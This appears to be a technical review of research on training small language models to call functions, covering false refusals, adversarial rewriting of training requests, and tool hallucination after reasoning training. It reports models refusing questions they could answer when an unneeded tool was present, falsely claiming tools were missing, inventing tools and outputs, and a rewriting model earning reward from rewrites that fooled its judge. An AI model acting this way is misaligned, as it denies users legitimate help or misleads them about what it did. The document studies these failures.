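Here p is the probability that the model gives to each token in the bad part of the reply. A token at 90% adds 2.3 to the sum, and one at 10% adds 0.1. The third method, negative preference optimisation, also makes the bad reply less likely, but its effect weakens once the reply is much less likely than it was before this stage. A control model had 300 more steps of SFT alone.

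| Further training | Harder office tasks | Online shop | Live call accuracy | Irrelevance detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only (control) | 81.3% | 83.7% | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| Unlikelihood | 77.8% | 62.9% | 77.9% | 66.2% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 77.4% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 58.3% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 78.7% | 67.1% | 76.3% | 69.2% |
| Unlikelihood, refusal pairs only | 78.7% | 87.8% | 79.4% | 36.2% |

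None of the three full versions beat the control on either set of tasks, and all of them called useless tools more often. One reason is that the filter had already removed almost all false refusals. The control called a function on every simple Python request, so the refusal pairs had little left to correct and could only make the model more likely to call functions. None of the pairs had declining a near-miss tool as the better reply, so none of them discouraged unnecessary calls.

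The last row shows this most clearly. With refusal pairs alone, the model called a tool on almost two-thirds of the requests that no tool could serve. It also had the best score in the shop, where 12 of the 13 kinds of task need calls. A developer whose users rarely ask for anything unsupported might accept this trade-off, but the model had become more likely to call tools without getting better at judging when to call them.

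The other pairs caused most of the drop in performance in the shop. One kind of pair penalised handling items one by one when a single call could handle them all. After unlikelihood training, success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%.

These experiments do not show whether refusal pairs could have fixed the first model, which had hundreds of false refusals. Kovalenko and Redchych started an earlier round of training from that model, but errors in their loss functions spoiled it. One error was that the loss penalised the marker that closes a call, which correct calls also need, and two of the methods then left 29% to 68% of calls unclosed.

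Pötzsch and colleagues saw a similar shift when they trained Granite-4.1-3B on TOUMAII, in which the better reply is always a call. In four runs on separate slices of the data, irrelevance detection fell from 76.0% to between 65.8% and 69.2%, while live call accuracy rose by about one point. Ross and colleagues got larger gains from preference training than from SFT, but in many of their pairs the better reply was to ask a question or decline.

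### Other model families

Kovalenko and Redchych also trained Qwen3-1.7B, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Falcon3-3B on the filtered data, with and without the office declines. They didn't train these models on the unfiltered data, the near-miss declines or the pairs, so the evidence for the collapse into refusals and for its most successful remedy comes only from Qwen3-4B.

| Model | Irrelevance detection: original | Filtered data | With office declines | Shop tasks: filtered data | With office declines |
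|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 82.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.2% | 35.4% | 43.8% | 53.6% | 45.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 87.5% | 73.8% | 78.8% | 39.7% | 34.5% |
| Falcon3-3B | 34.6% | 34.2% | 37.9% | 35.4% | 17.4% |

The original Phi-4-mini has an official irrelevance score of 100% because BFCL's software can't parse the formats it uses for calls, so it appears never to call anything. The 87.5% in the table comes from parsing the same replies more leniently.

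Training on the filtered data cut Qwen3-1.7B's irrelevance detection by 46 points but did far less harm to the larger Qwen3 model. Falcon3-3B's score had little room to fall because the model declined only about a third of the irrelevance items before this training.

The office declines raised irrelevance detection by 8.3 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 5 points in Phi-4-mini, so the finding about cues doesn't hold strictly in every model. Kovalenko and Redchych attribute these gains to a general tendency to do less. That explanation fits Phi-4-mini, whose calls per shop task fell from 1.96 to 1.01. It fits Qwen3-1.7B less well, because that model's call accuracy on BFCL's single-turn requests didn't fall.

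The method can make a model nearly stop calling functions that are available. After Falcon3-3B was trained on the office declines, in which a function was missing, its calls per shop task fell from 6.20 to 0.01, although all the shop functions were present. Kovalenko and Redchych don't report what it wrote instead, so some of its replies may have been false missing-tool reports and others plain inaction.

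### When an unneeded tool stops the model from answering

Besides denying that they have a tool, models sometimes treat a narrow tool as the limit of what they can do and refuse questions they could answer from memory. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Tools Get in the Way* with 500 easy questions in ten subjects. They asked each question once with no tool and once with a tool from the same subject that couldn't supply the answer. For example, they paired "What is the capital of Australia?" with a function that looks up data like a city's current population.

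The run without a tool shows that the model knows the answer. If the model then fails on the same question with the tool in its prompt, the tool's presence is the likely cause. BFCL's irrelevance test does not include this comparison. The last column below shows the effect of an added instruction.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool | Called the unneeded tool | Correct, unneeded tool and instruction |
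|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Across the six models, correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. In one example, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool. With a weather function available, it said it could only provide weather information.

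Flash-Lite failed on 76.6% of the questions but called the tool on only 7.8%, so at least 68.8% of its replies were wrong without a call. All of these replies would pass BFCL's irrelevance test. Llama 3.3 70B called the tool on 76% of the questions, so needless calls could account for most of its failures. The exact number of denials is unknown because the judge, itself a Gemini model, recorded only whether each answer was correct.

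The loss was often worst when the tool came closest to answering the question. When the models had a function for definite integrals, the median score on indefinite integrals was 37%. With an earlier successful call in the same conversation, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost, but lost 232 others.

None of the six models is known to be small in the sense used here, and size did not predict the result well. GPT-OSS, with 20 billion parameters, lost almost none of its answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a third. Llama 3.2 3B got worse at arithmetic when Zeng and colleagues gave it a Python interpreter, which suggests that small models can lose just as much, although bad calls may explain that result better than false reports that the tool was missing.

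The instruction in the last column told the model that its tools were optional, that they didn't limit its general knowledge, and that it should answer directly if no tool suited the question. This recovered most of the lost answers in four models. On questions that did need the tool, GPT-OSS's tool use fell from 94.4% to 72.4%, and its correct answers fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. But Flash-Lite's rose from 78.8% to 95.8% and Llama's from 35.0% to 87.2%, so the instruction helped those two models on both kinds of question.

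## Adversarial rewriting of training requests

Developers usually finish a training set before training begins, so many of its examples show the model things it can already do. Hammer's developers removed the correct tool from some examples, but they chose those examples without checking which ones their model got wrong. In *Exploring Weaknesses in Function Call Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Guo, Bo and colleagues at Tongji University and ByteDance trained a second language model to reword requests so that the function-calling model failed. They then trained the function-calling model on those failures. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gained five points on BFCL but called useless tools more often.

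### Three models and two rewards

The method starts from seed examples, each with a request and its correct response. The query model, Qwen2.5-7B, uses both to write a new version of the request. The judge, Qwen3-32B, decides whether the new version is still a request for the same thing. The function-calling model, which the developer wants to improve, then answers the new version.

The judge first answers the rewritten request without reasoning, and a program compares the function it calls with the one in the correct response. The program ignores the arguments because several values may be acceptable. If the function names match, the judge then reasons about whether the rewrite has lost an important detail and whether it still reads like a user's request. The query model sometimes wrote from the assistant's point of view, which caused the function-calling model to respond as the user.

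The two rewards follow from these steps:

judge reward = +1 if the rewrite passes both checks, −1 otherwise

query reward = +1 if the judge reward is +1 and the function-calling model answers wrongly, −1 otherwise

The query model trains on the second reward. Suppose that the seed request is "What will the weather be in Oslo on 12 March?", the only tool is `get_weather`, and the correct response calls it with Oslo and 12 March. The query model might produce these four rewrites:

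| Rewrite | Judge | Function-calling model | Query reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I land in Norway's capital on 12 March. Will I need an umbrella?" | Passes it | Calls `get_weather` with "Norway" as the city | +1 |
| "Tell me the weather in Oslo on 12 March." | Passes it | Makes the correct call | −1 |
| "When does the train to Oslo leave on 12 March?" | Rejects it, because it no longer leads to `get_weather` | – | −1 |
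| "Will I need an umbrella on 12 March?" | Should reject it, because the city is gone | Asks which city | −1, or +1 if the judge misses the gap |

The first rewrite becomes a training example, with the original call as its correct response. The second and third both receive a reward of −1, although one was too easy and the other was faulty, so the query model's reward doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes.

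Reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few phrasings that earn the reward. To discourage this, Guo and colleagues add a bonus for variety, so that the query model maximises

average reward + 0.05 × average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of rewrites in a batch

Identical rewrites get no bonus because the cosine similarity of their embeddings is 1. Unrelated rewrites get a bonus of about 0.05, a mild incentive worth as much as a 2.5-percentage-point rise in the query model's success rate.

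They also stop the query model's training early, once its average reward changes by less than 0.2 (10 points in the success rate) from one step to the next within ten steps. They keep successful rewrites from all of training, because a fully trained query model would repeat itself. The published pseudocode instead collects rewrites with negative rewards, which would be the easy and faulty ones, but this contradicts the rest of the paper and is probably a mistake.

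The function-calling model then trains on the successful rewrites and the seeds. If it trains by reinforcement learning, it gets a reward of +1 for a correct response and −1 for any other. In the next round, the query model has to find weaknesses in the improved model.

### Results for the 0.6-billion-parameter model

The seeds were about 1,700 hand-labelled examples from an internal dataset based on real tools, with requests in Chinese and English. The second round added 300 public examples that need several calls at once. In each round, Guo and colleagues randomly drew about 5,100 rewrites, roughly three per seed. For comparison, they also drew 5,100 "ordinary" rewrites of the same seeds, written by a language model that had not been trained to cause failures.

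The table shows Qwen3-0.6B before training and after two rounds. Relevance appears as a count because the test has only 18 requests, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*.

| Training | Rewrites | Overall | Call accuracy | Live call accuracy | Relevance, out of 18 | Irrelevance detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.3% | 56.7% | 53.9% | 12 | 90.4% |
| Full SFT | Ordinary | 33.6% | 38.6% | 55.0% | 11 | 78.2% |
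| Full SFT | Adversarial | 34.9% | 55.0% | 50.6% | 16 | 54.6% |
| LoRA | Ordinary | 37.8% | 48.6% | 58.6% | 15 | 75.2% |
| LoRA | Adversarial | 39.4% | 52.4% | 60.0% | 16 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | Ordinary | 42.6% | 64.3% | 61.4% | 15 | 72.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | Adversarial | 44.2% | 69.1% | 61.8% | 14 | 75.1% |

With reinforcement learning, ordinary rewrites raised the overall score by 3.3 points, and adversarial ones added another 1.6. Adversarial rewrites also scored higher than ordinary ones by 1.6 points with LoRA and 1.4 with full SFT, so the gain is less likely to be luck. But scores varied by more than these gains between rounds. After the first round of reinforcement learning, the adversarial version scored 39.1%, slightly below the untrained model and two points below the ordinary version.

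Guo and colleagues didn't train a version on the seeds alone, so the 3.3-point gain could come mostly from the hand-labelled seeds and the reinforcement learning rather than the rewording. They don't say whether the ordinary rewrites had to pass the judge. If they didn't, some of the adversarial rewrites' advantage may come from filtering out bad examples.

### Why the untrained model scored so well on irrelevance

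Irrelevance detection fell from 90.4% to 75.1% after training, so on requests with no suitable tool, the model went from making a call about one time in ten to about one in four. Guo and colleagues explain that the untrained model tends to reject a wide range of requests. The relevance test supports this, since the untrained model made no call on 6 of the 18 requests that had a suitable tool. Before training, Qwen3-4B called a function on all 18 but scored only 62.2% on irrelevance detection.

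Some of those apparent rejections may have been failed calls. Guo and colleagues put the tool definitions in the prompt as plain text instead of using the model's built-in format. As with Phi-4-mini, any calls that BFCL's software couldn't read would have raised the irrelevance score. Training on correctly written calls would then lower that score even if the model's judgement stayed the same.

Still, a user of the trained model will see more useless calls. On BFCL's live requests, reinforcement learning with adversarial rewrites raised call accuracy by 7.9 points and lowered irrelevance detection by 15.3 points. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the trained model is better as long as fewer than about 34% of requests are unsupported. If a useless call does five times as much harm, the limit falls to about 9%. The test's 18 relevance requests are too few to show whether the model also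 got better at telling supported requests from unsupported ones.

To target this weakness, a query model could reword a supported request into one that the listed tool can't quite serve, so that the correct response is to decline. This would produce examples like the near-miss declines in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, but chosen for the errors the function-calling model makes.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and reinforcement learning

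Full SFT was the worst of the three methods with either set of rewrites. It lowered the overall score by four to six points from the untrained model's, a drop Guo and colleagues attribute to overfitting. LoRA changed the score little, and only reinforcement learning clearly raised it.

Ni and colleagues trained the same model on public data, and the training methods ranked in much the same order. Plain SFT lowered the overall score, while reinforcement learning alone raised it by two points, to 49.4%. SFT on a larger model's written reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, reached 50.4%. Before training, the model scored eight points higher than in Guo and colleagues' tests, with a different prompt that had it reason before answering. The test setup can therefore affect the score more than the adversarial procedure, which added less than five points.

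A larger comparison limits how far this ranking applies. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) trained six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on three public datasets and a mixture of them. LoRA gave the best result in 15 of 18 cases when the test examples came from the dataset a model had trained on. On data like APIGen's, it raised the 0.6B model's accuracy from 66.0% to 85.6%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 79.2%. On test examples from other datasets, reinforcement learning won 29 of 54 comparisons, but its average lead over LoRA was less than one point.

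BFCL differs from ByteDance's internal data, so Guo and colleagues' test is of the second kind. On unfamiliar data, reinforcement learning did especially well with the smallest model (0.6B), winning five of six comparisons if the mixture is left out. In the sixth, it cut accuracy from 66.0% to 46.8%, while LoRA lost only a point. A developer whose assistant will always use the same tools has good reason to try LoRA first, especially since reinforcement learning needs much more computation per example.

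Laskar and colleagues also found that full SFT did worse than LoRA, though they tested full SFT only on the 4B model. It scored 3.5 to 7.6 points lower on all three datasets.

### Larger models

Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment on three larger models, using only reinforcement learning. These are the scores after the second round:

| Model | Overall: untrained | Ordinary | Adversarial | Irrelevance: untrained | Ordinary | Adversarial |
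|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.3% | 42.6% | 44.2% | 90.4% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.8% | 47.3% | 49.9% | 55.6% | 78.1% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 51.0% | 52.9% | 62.2% | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6% | 53.0% | 52.9% | 71.4% | 70.0% | 69.8% |

The paper's text refers to the second model as Qwen2.5-7B, but the gains it quotes, 2.61 and 6.05 points, match the table's figures for the 3B model.

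The four models' irrelevance scores ranged from 55.6% to 90.4% before training and from 69.8% to 75.1% after training on adversarial rewrites. The same training made the 0.6B model call tools more readily and the 3B model less readily, which suggests that the mix of examples largely determined how readily the models called tools afterward. Guo and colleagues mention irrelevance examples among their seeds but don't give the proportion, which a developer would need to know to change the result.

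They also report that several scores fell after the first round and recovered after the second, and they take this as evidence for training in stages. A simpler explanation is that the models may have stopped writing several calls at once, because the first round concentrated on requests that need only one. In five of the six runs on the three larger models, call accuracy on BFCL's non-live requests fell by 18 to 39 points after the first round. On live requests, the same models lost at most 1.4 points and mostly improved. According to EvalScope's counts, 400 of the 1,150 non-live requests need several calls at once, compared with 40 of the 1,351 live ones. The second round added 300 examples with several calls, and the non-live scores recovered. Including those examples from the start might have avoided the drop.

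Qwen3-8B ended almost three points below its starting score. Guo and colleagues suggest that a strong function-calling model makes few real mistakes, so the query model earns more of its rewards from bad rewrites that the judge wrongly accepts. They also suspect that a larger model needs a larger query model and a stricter judge. These explanations can't account for the whole loss, because ordinary rewrites lowered the score just as much, and those didn't come from a query model that had learned to exploit the judge.

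### When the judge misses a lost detail

A bad rewrite can leave out a detail the call needs, as in "Will I need an umbrella on 12 March?", which names no city. The judge may guess Oslo or any other city, and its call will pass the first check because only the function name counts. If the second check also misses the gap, the function-calling model's sensible question, "Which city?", counts as a failure. The query model receives a reward of +1, and the vague request enters the training set with a call for Oslo as the correct response. This trains the function-calling model to invent an argument. AskToAct also removes details from complete requests, but it makes a question the correct reply.

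Keeping only the rewrites that the function-calling model fails on concentrates such errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rewrites accepted by the judge have lost a detail, and the model "fails" on all of them. If it also fails on half of the 950 sound rewrites, the training set has 525 examples, and about 10% are bad. A stronger model that fails on only a tenth of the sound rewrites leaves 145 examples, of which 34% are bad. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but the stronger model gets much worse data. This would help explain why adversarial rewriting lost its advantage over ordinary rewriting at eight billion parameters.

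Guo and colleagues don't report how many rewrites the judge rejected or how their trained models respond when a detail is missing. The seed data are private, so outside researchers can't inspect the examples or repeat the experiment exactly.

One possible safeguard is to recheck the reference answer when the model fails. In *LoopTool*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) have a judge compare the model's answer with the reference answer. If the model's answer is better, it becomes the new reference, and if both are wrong, they discard the example. They then generate four new examples from each remaining failure. Leaving out the check lowered the overall BFCL score by 1.7 points in each of the two rounds they tested.

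With LoopTool, Qwen3-8B rose from 66.3% to 74.9% overall and from 79.1% to 87.7% on irrelevance, so a model of that size still had room to improve. The judge was Qwen3-32B, the same model that Guo and colleagues used, but its task was easier in LoopTool because it only had to compare two answers and no other model was being trained to fool it. The benefit also grew with model size in LoopTool. A second round added 1.8 points for the 8B model and only 0.7 for the 0.6B one, perhaps because a larger model's attempts more often include a correct answer.

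In the umbrella example, the judge would see "Which city?" beside the call for Oslo and could choose the question. But the reference answers in LoopTool's training examples are tool calls, so its results don't show how well the check would handle questions.

### Augmented data without the originals

In *Data-Driven Function Calling Improvements in Large Language Model for Online Financial QA*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well original and augmented examples work separately, which Guo and colleagues did not do. Their system answers financial questions on YuanBao, Tencent's chat platform, where users may call Tencent "700", its stock code, or "Goose Factory", its nickname.

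Their method, AugFC, looks for gaps in the data instead of errors by the model. It measures how varied a parameter's values are by their entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of examples with each value. If eight companies appear equally often across the dataset, H is 3 bits. Now suppose that, among questions about dividends, 95% name Tencent and the rest name one other company. H for that group is only about 0.3 bits. A model trained on such data might learn to fill in Tencent whenever someone asks about dividends, even if the user names no company.

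AugFC treats a parameter as a blind spot if its values are varied overall but repetitive within every group of similar requests. A language model then writes new requests with rarer values, and AugFC keeps them only if they make the group more varied.

For the main comparison, Tang and colleagues used 90% of APIGen's public examples as the originals. The table gives F1 scores for choosing the right tool, averaged over six test sets.

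| Training data | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 67.4 | 75.8 |
| Originals only | 67.7 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| Augmented only | 65.2 | 71.3 | 75.8 |
| Both | 72.6 | 78.6 | 80.6 |

On their own, the augmented examples helped the two smaller models less than the originals did, and they didn't help the largest. Only the two sets combined did better than the originals alone. The gain at 7B may be slightly larger than the table shows, since the six published scores average 79.4, not the 78.6 listed. The 7B model gained 10 points on Nexus Raven but lost up to 3 points on three other sets.

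Adding examples didn't always help. When Tang and colleagues replaced the search for blind spots with random sampling, the 7B model scored 74.2 and the 32B model 76.5, both lower than with the originals alone. Only the 1.5B model still gained, reaching 68.9. The choice of examples to augment therefore mattered. Guo and colleagues' query model is based on the same idea.

Tang and colleagues had two experts review 500 augmented examples from the financial system. The experts found 90% usable as they were, 6% in need of small corrections and 4% too faulty to keep. Such a review would have been especially useful for the adversarial rewrites, where a faulty example is more likely to survive the selection.

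The F1 scores measure only whether a model picks the right tool, so they don't show whether the added variety made models more likely to call a useless one. In a trial on the live system, reviewers preferred the new version's results in 72% of cases and the old version's in 16%. The new version was trained on augmented data and with reinforcement learning, while the old one had only SFT on the original data, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two changes.

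## Reasoning training, preference training and invented tools

Reinforcement learning improved the tool calls of Guo and colleagues' smallest model but also made it call useless tools more often. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) report a far larger side effect in *The Reasoning Trap*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason before calling tools, which doubled its score on tool tasks. But when a user asked for a tool the model didn't have, it acted as if it had the tool or made up an answer 90% of the time, up from 35% before training. Yin and colleagues argue that reasoning training itself is the cause. Others blame rewards that never give credit for declining, and this explanation fits more of the evidence.

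### A missing tool and an unrelated tool

Yin and colleagues' test, SimpleToolHalluBench, has two requests written by ChatGPT-4o for each of 296 tools. Reviewers removed requests that a model could partly answer from memory.

In the no-tool setting, the prompt lists no tools and the user asks for one by name, for example `get_restaurant_address` to find the Blue Elephant Restaurant. Before any reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville". The reply contained no call that a program could run, and the user would get a false address. Because the user supplies the tool's name, this setting mainly tests whether a model accepts a false premise.

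In the distractor setting, the prompt lists one unrelated tool, and the user describes a task without naming a tool. One user wants a car to take a different route, but the only tool updates the car's sensor calibration. Qwen2.5-7B called it, saying that up-to-date calibration would help with navigation. Without any reasoning training, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 295 of the 296 requests, although it abstained on 54% of BFCL's irrelevance items in Sassella and colleagues' run. Much of that difference may come from the prompt, which explains how to call functions but not what to do if none fits.

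DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, judges the replies. It counts a reply as a hallucination if the model does any of the following:

- says that the missing tool exists or can be called, or claims to use it
- answers the request directly
- makes up a tool for the job
- uses the distractor.

A reply passes if it says the tool is unavailable, or if it only shows how the user could call the tool if they had it. Unlike BFCL's irrelevance test, this test has a rule against direct answers. Yin and colleagues checked some judgements by hand and agreed with most of them, but don't give an agreement rate.

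### How the rate rose with training

For the main experiment, Yin and colleagues used ReCall, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards a model for completing tasks with tools. The tasks came from SynTool, a synthetic dataset. They also trained a version that called tools without reasoning first. The last two rows show attempted remedies, described below.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucinated, no tool | Hallucinated, distractor | Reward on tool tasks |
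|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning version, with added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning version, after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The two training runs used the same data and settings apart from the reasoning step, so Yin and colleagues attribute most of the rise to reasoning. But the version that called tools directly also learned much less, with its reward rising by 0.06 compared with 0.23 for the reasoning version. For each 0.01 of reward gained, the no-tool rate rose by 1.1 points in the direct version and 2.4 points in the reasoning version. Reasoning still looks worse on this measure, but the gap is much smaller than in the final scores. Comparing the two versions at the same reward would be fairer.

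In a second experiment, they trained the model on grade-school maths problems without tools. Both hallucination rates rose as its maths improved, so practice at calling tools can't be the only cause.

They also compared existing models with their reasoning counterparts:

| Model | No tool: standard | No tool: reasoning | Distractor: standard | Distractor: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 78.7% |
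| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, July 2025 | 3.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek, 671B | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, about 1,000B | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

All 16 comparisons show a difference in the same direction, but some are weak evidence. For Qwen3-8B without tools, the difference is four replies out of 296. The reasoning versions in the first two rows learned from DeepSeek-R1's written answers, and neither started from the standard model it is compared with. The Qwen version started from a model specialised in maths, so its weaker handling of tools may have little to do with reasoning.

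The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an unsettled debate over whether reasoning models hallucinate more. It cites evidence that SFT combined with reinforcement learning can reduce hallucination, while either alone tends to increase it. The models in the first two rows were trained on reasoning with SFT alone, and their no-tool rates rose the most.

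### Rewards that never credit declining

Yin and colleagues considered whether the training had made the model worse at following instructions. Its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, and its score on BFCL's multi-turn conversations rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. However, none of these tests measures whether a model still declines when it should.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that the reward explains the results. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem. Five are correct and earn 1, two are wrong and earn 0, and in one the model answers "I can't tell", which also earns 0. The refusal scores below the average of 0.625, so training makes it less likely, as it does the wrong answers. If all eight attempts earn 0, the model learns nothing from the problem. Training can therefore make refusals less likely but never more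 likely, and the habit of always answering may carry over to requests that need a missing tool.

Evidence from outside tool use supports this. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition maths with reinforcement learning, and refusals fell sharply in all four. Qwen2.5-7B then refused only 2% of maths problems that had been made unanswerable, although it was prompted to say "I don't know" if it didn't know. When they made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded refusals on those, it refused 90% of the unanswerable problems it was tested on. Accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school maths and stayed at 72% on a harder set.

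Both versions learned to reason, so reasoning training doesn't have to eliminate refusals. The second version also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%, but the test included no answerable questions, so this version may have been refusing those too.

A related explanation is that SynTool always supplies the tools a task needs. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) attributes habitual tool use to such training and adds practice runs without tools. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls during training that rewarded only correct answers. Constant access to tools can't explain the rise in invented tool calls after maths training, but those maths problems always had an answer, so that training never rewarded declining either.

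None of this fully explains why the reasoning version got so much worse than the one that called tools directly, since neither earned anything for declining. Reasoning may strengthen the habit, or the reasoning version may have learned more from the same reward. To separate these explanations, Yin and colleagues would need to repeat both runs with some tasks that reward declining.

### What the strict judge adds

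The judge applied the same rules before and after training, so its strictness alone can't cause a rise. But it counts direct answers as hallucinations, so the rate could rise if a model trained on maths answered directly more often without calling more tools. Yin and colleagues don't separate direct answers from invented tool calls, so their 90% includes both. It still measures serious errors, because the model can't know the answers to these requests without the tool.

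### Changes inside the model

Yin and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations before and after maths training, using a measure called centred kernel alignment:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

K is a table of how similar the original model's activations are for each pair of inputs, and L is the same table for the trained model. HSIC measures how closely two tables agree. A CKA of 1 means the pattern of similarities is unchanged, and 0 means the old pattern is gone. CKA stayed above 0.9 for maths problems but fell below 0.75 for tool requests in the early and middle layers. Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning training disrupts how the model represents tools.

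The evidence for this is weak. Tool requests were unlike the training data, and the model's representations of other unfamiliar requests might have changed just as much. The paper's appendix reports that in the SynTool-trained model, which had the 90% hallucination rate, CKA fell to about 0.86–0.88 in the early layers for both tool tasks and maths problems. A model can therefore have a high hallucination rate without a change specific to tools.

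They also trained simple classifiers to distinguish correct replies from hallucinated ones using the model's activations. The best signals came from the later layers, where the classifiers were around 64% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Prompting and preference training

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the reasoning version. The first, an instruction not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide, lowered the no-tool rate by less than three points. It didn't forbid calling an unrelated tool that was in the list, so it could hardly have helped in the distractor setting.

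The second remedy was direct preference optimisation, which trained the model to favour reporting that a needed tool was missing over making up a tool and its output, and to favour calling an available tool over refusing. This training reversed about 60% of the rise in the no-tool rate, but the model lost almost half of its gain in reward. It still hallucinated more than the original Qwen2.5-7B.

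Yin and colleagues tested two remedies on one model, which can't establish their conclusion that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful. For instance, the 8B model that Ross and colleagues trained with RPO kept its call accuracy.

### Relign: changing tools or asking the user

An earlier method gives more reason for optimism. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, first posted in December 2024, introduced a training method called Relign. They divide hallucinated calls into two groups:

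- Tool-selection hallucinations include calls to invented or unrelated tools, and pointless repetition of the same call.
- Tool-usage hallucinations include badly formed calls and invented arguments.

Xu and colleagues argue that a model that can only call tools has no correct option when a tool or a detail is missing. They therefore add actions that let the model report that the available tools can't do the job (`ChangeTools`) or ask for missing information (`TalkToUser`).

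Training has two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, used 10,000 tasks, of which 4,000 were unchanged, 3,000 had their tools replaced with unsuitable ones, and 3,000 had details removed. The model learned to respond with a normal call, `ChangeTools` or `TalkToUser`. The second stage, direct preference optimisation, used preference pairs built from ten attempts sampled from the fine-tuned model in each round of a task. The pairs ranked a correct call first, `ChangeTools` or `TalkToUser` second, and a hallucinated call last.

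GPT-4o judged which calls were hallucinated. To assess relevance, it read the request and the tool's description and parameters, identified the tool's purpose, and chose one of three labels. "Irrelevant" meant that the tool had nothing to do with the request, "relevant" that it could help, and "unsure" that it might help or that the description was too vague. People agreed with 139 of 150 GPT-4o judgements about relevance and arguments. But a tool for Nintendo Switch games isn't completely irrelevant to a question about PlayStation games, so GPT-4o might miss the kind of error SABEval tests.

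The test had 348 ordinary tasks, 348 with unsuitable tools and 262 with missing details. The reliable pass rate below excludes successes that depended on a hallucinated call.

| Model | Hallucinated calls: before | After SFT | After Relign | Reliable pass rate: before | After Relign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA 7B | 56.5% | 29.0% | 18.3% | 62.5% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 23.4% | 14.6% | 65.3% | 77.2% |
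| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2% | 25.7% | 17.6% | 65.1% | 73.0% |

SFT produced most of the improvement. Preference training without it lowered Llama's rate only to 46.1%, perhaps because a model that rarely declines produces few good examples to prefer.

A model could lower its hallucination rate by making fewer calls, since a task with no calls counts as 0%. But Xu and colleagues report gains on ordinary tasks too. On APIBench, which Relign didn't train on, Llama's call accuracy rose by 1.7 to 2.8 points when the prompt included the right tool. Preference training therefore doesn't always make a model worse at ordinary tool use. However, GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and scored the main test, so the models may have learned its particular standards.

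### Relign on renamed tools

Relign was one of five methods that Qi and colleagues tested on renamed tools. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate of choosing a wrong or non-existent tool by 8.1 points with the original names but raised it by 4.8 points with new ones. Over six versions of the tool list, the model's average error rate rose slightly, from 41.4% to 42.4%. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern.

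These lists always contained a correct tool, so they couldn't test declining or asking, which is mainly what Relign teaches. Relign also reduced total errors from 103 to 86 in another of their experiments, which gave Llama 240 requests in pairs. The two requests in each pair needed different tools from the same list.

Their own method, EscapeGuard, increases the model's attention to the tool definitions when its activations suggest that it expects a different tool. Without further training, EscapeGuard cut Llama's rate of wrong calls from 41.3% to 29.6% on Xu and colleagues' 348 tasks with unsuitable tools. Qi and colleagues don't report Relign's result on those tasks, so the two methods can't be compared on them.

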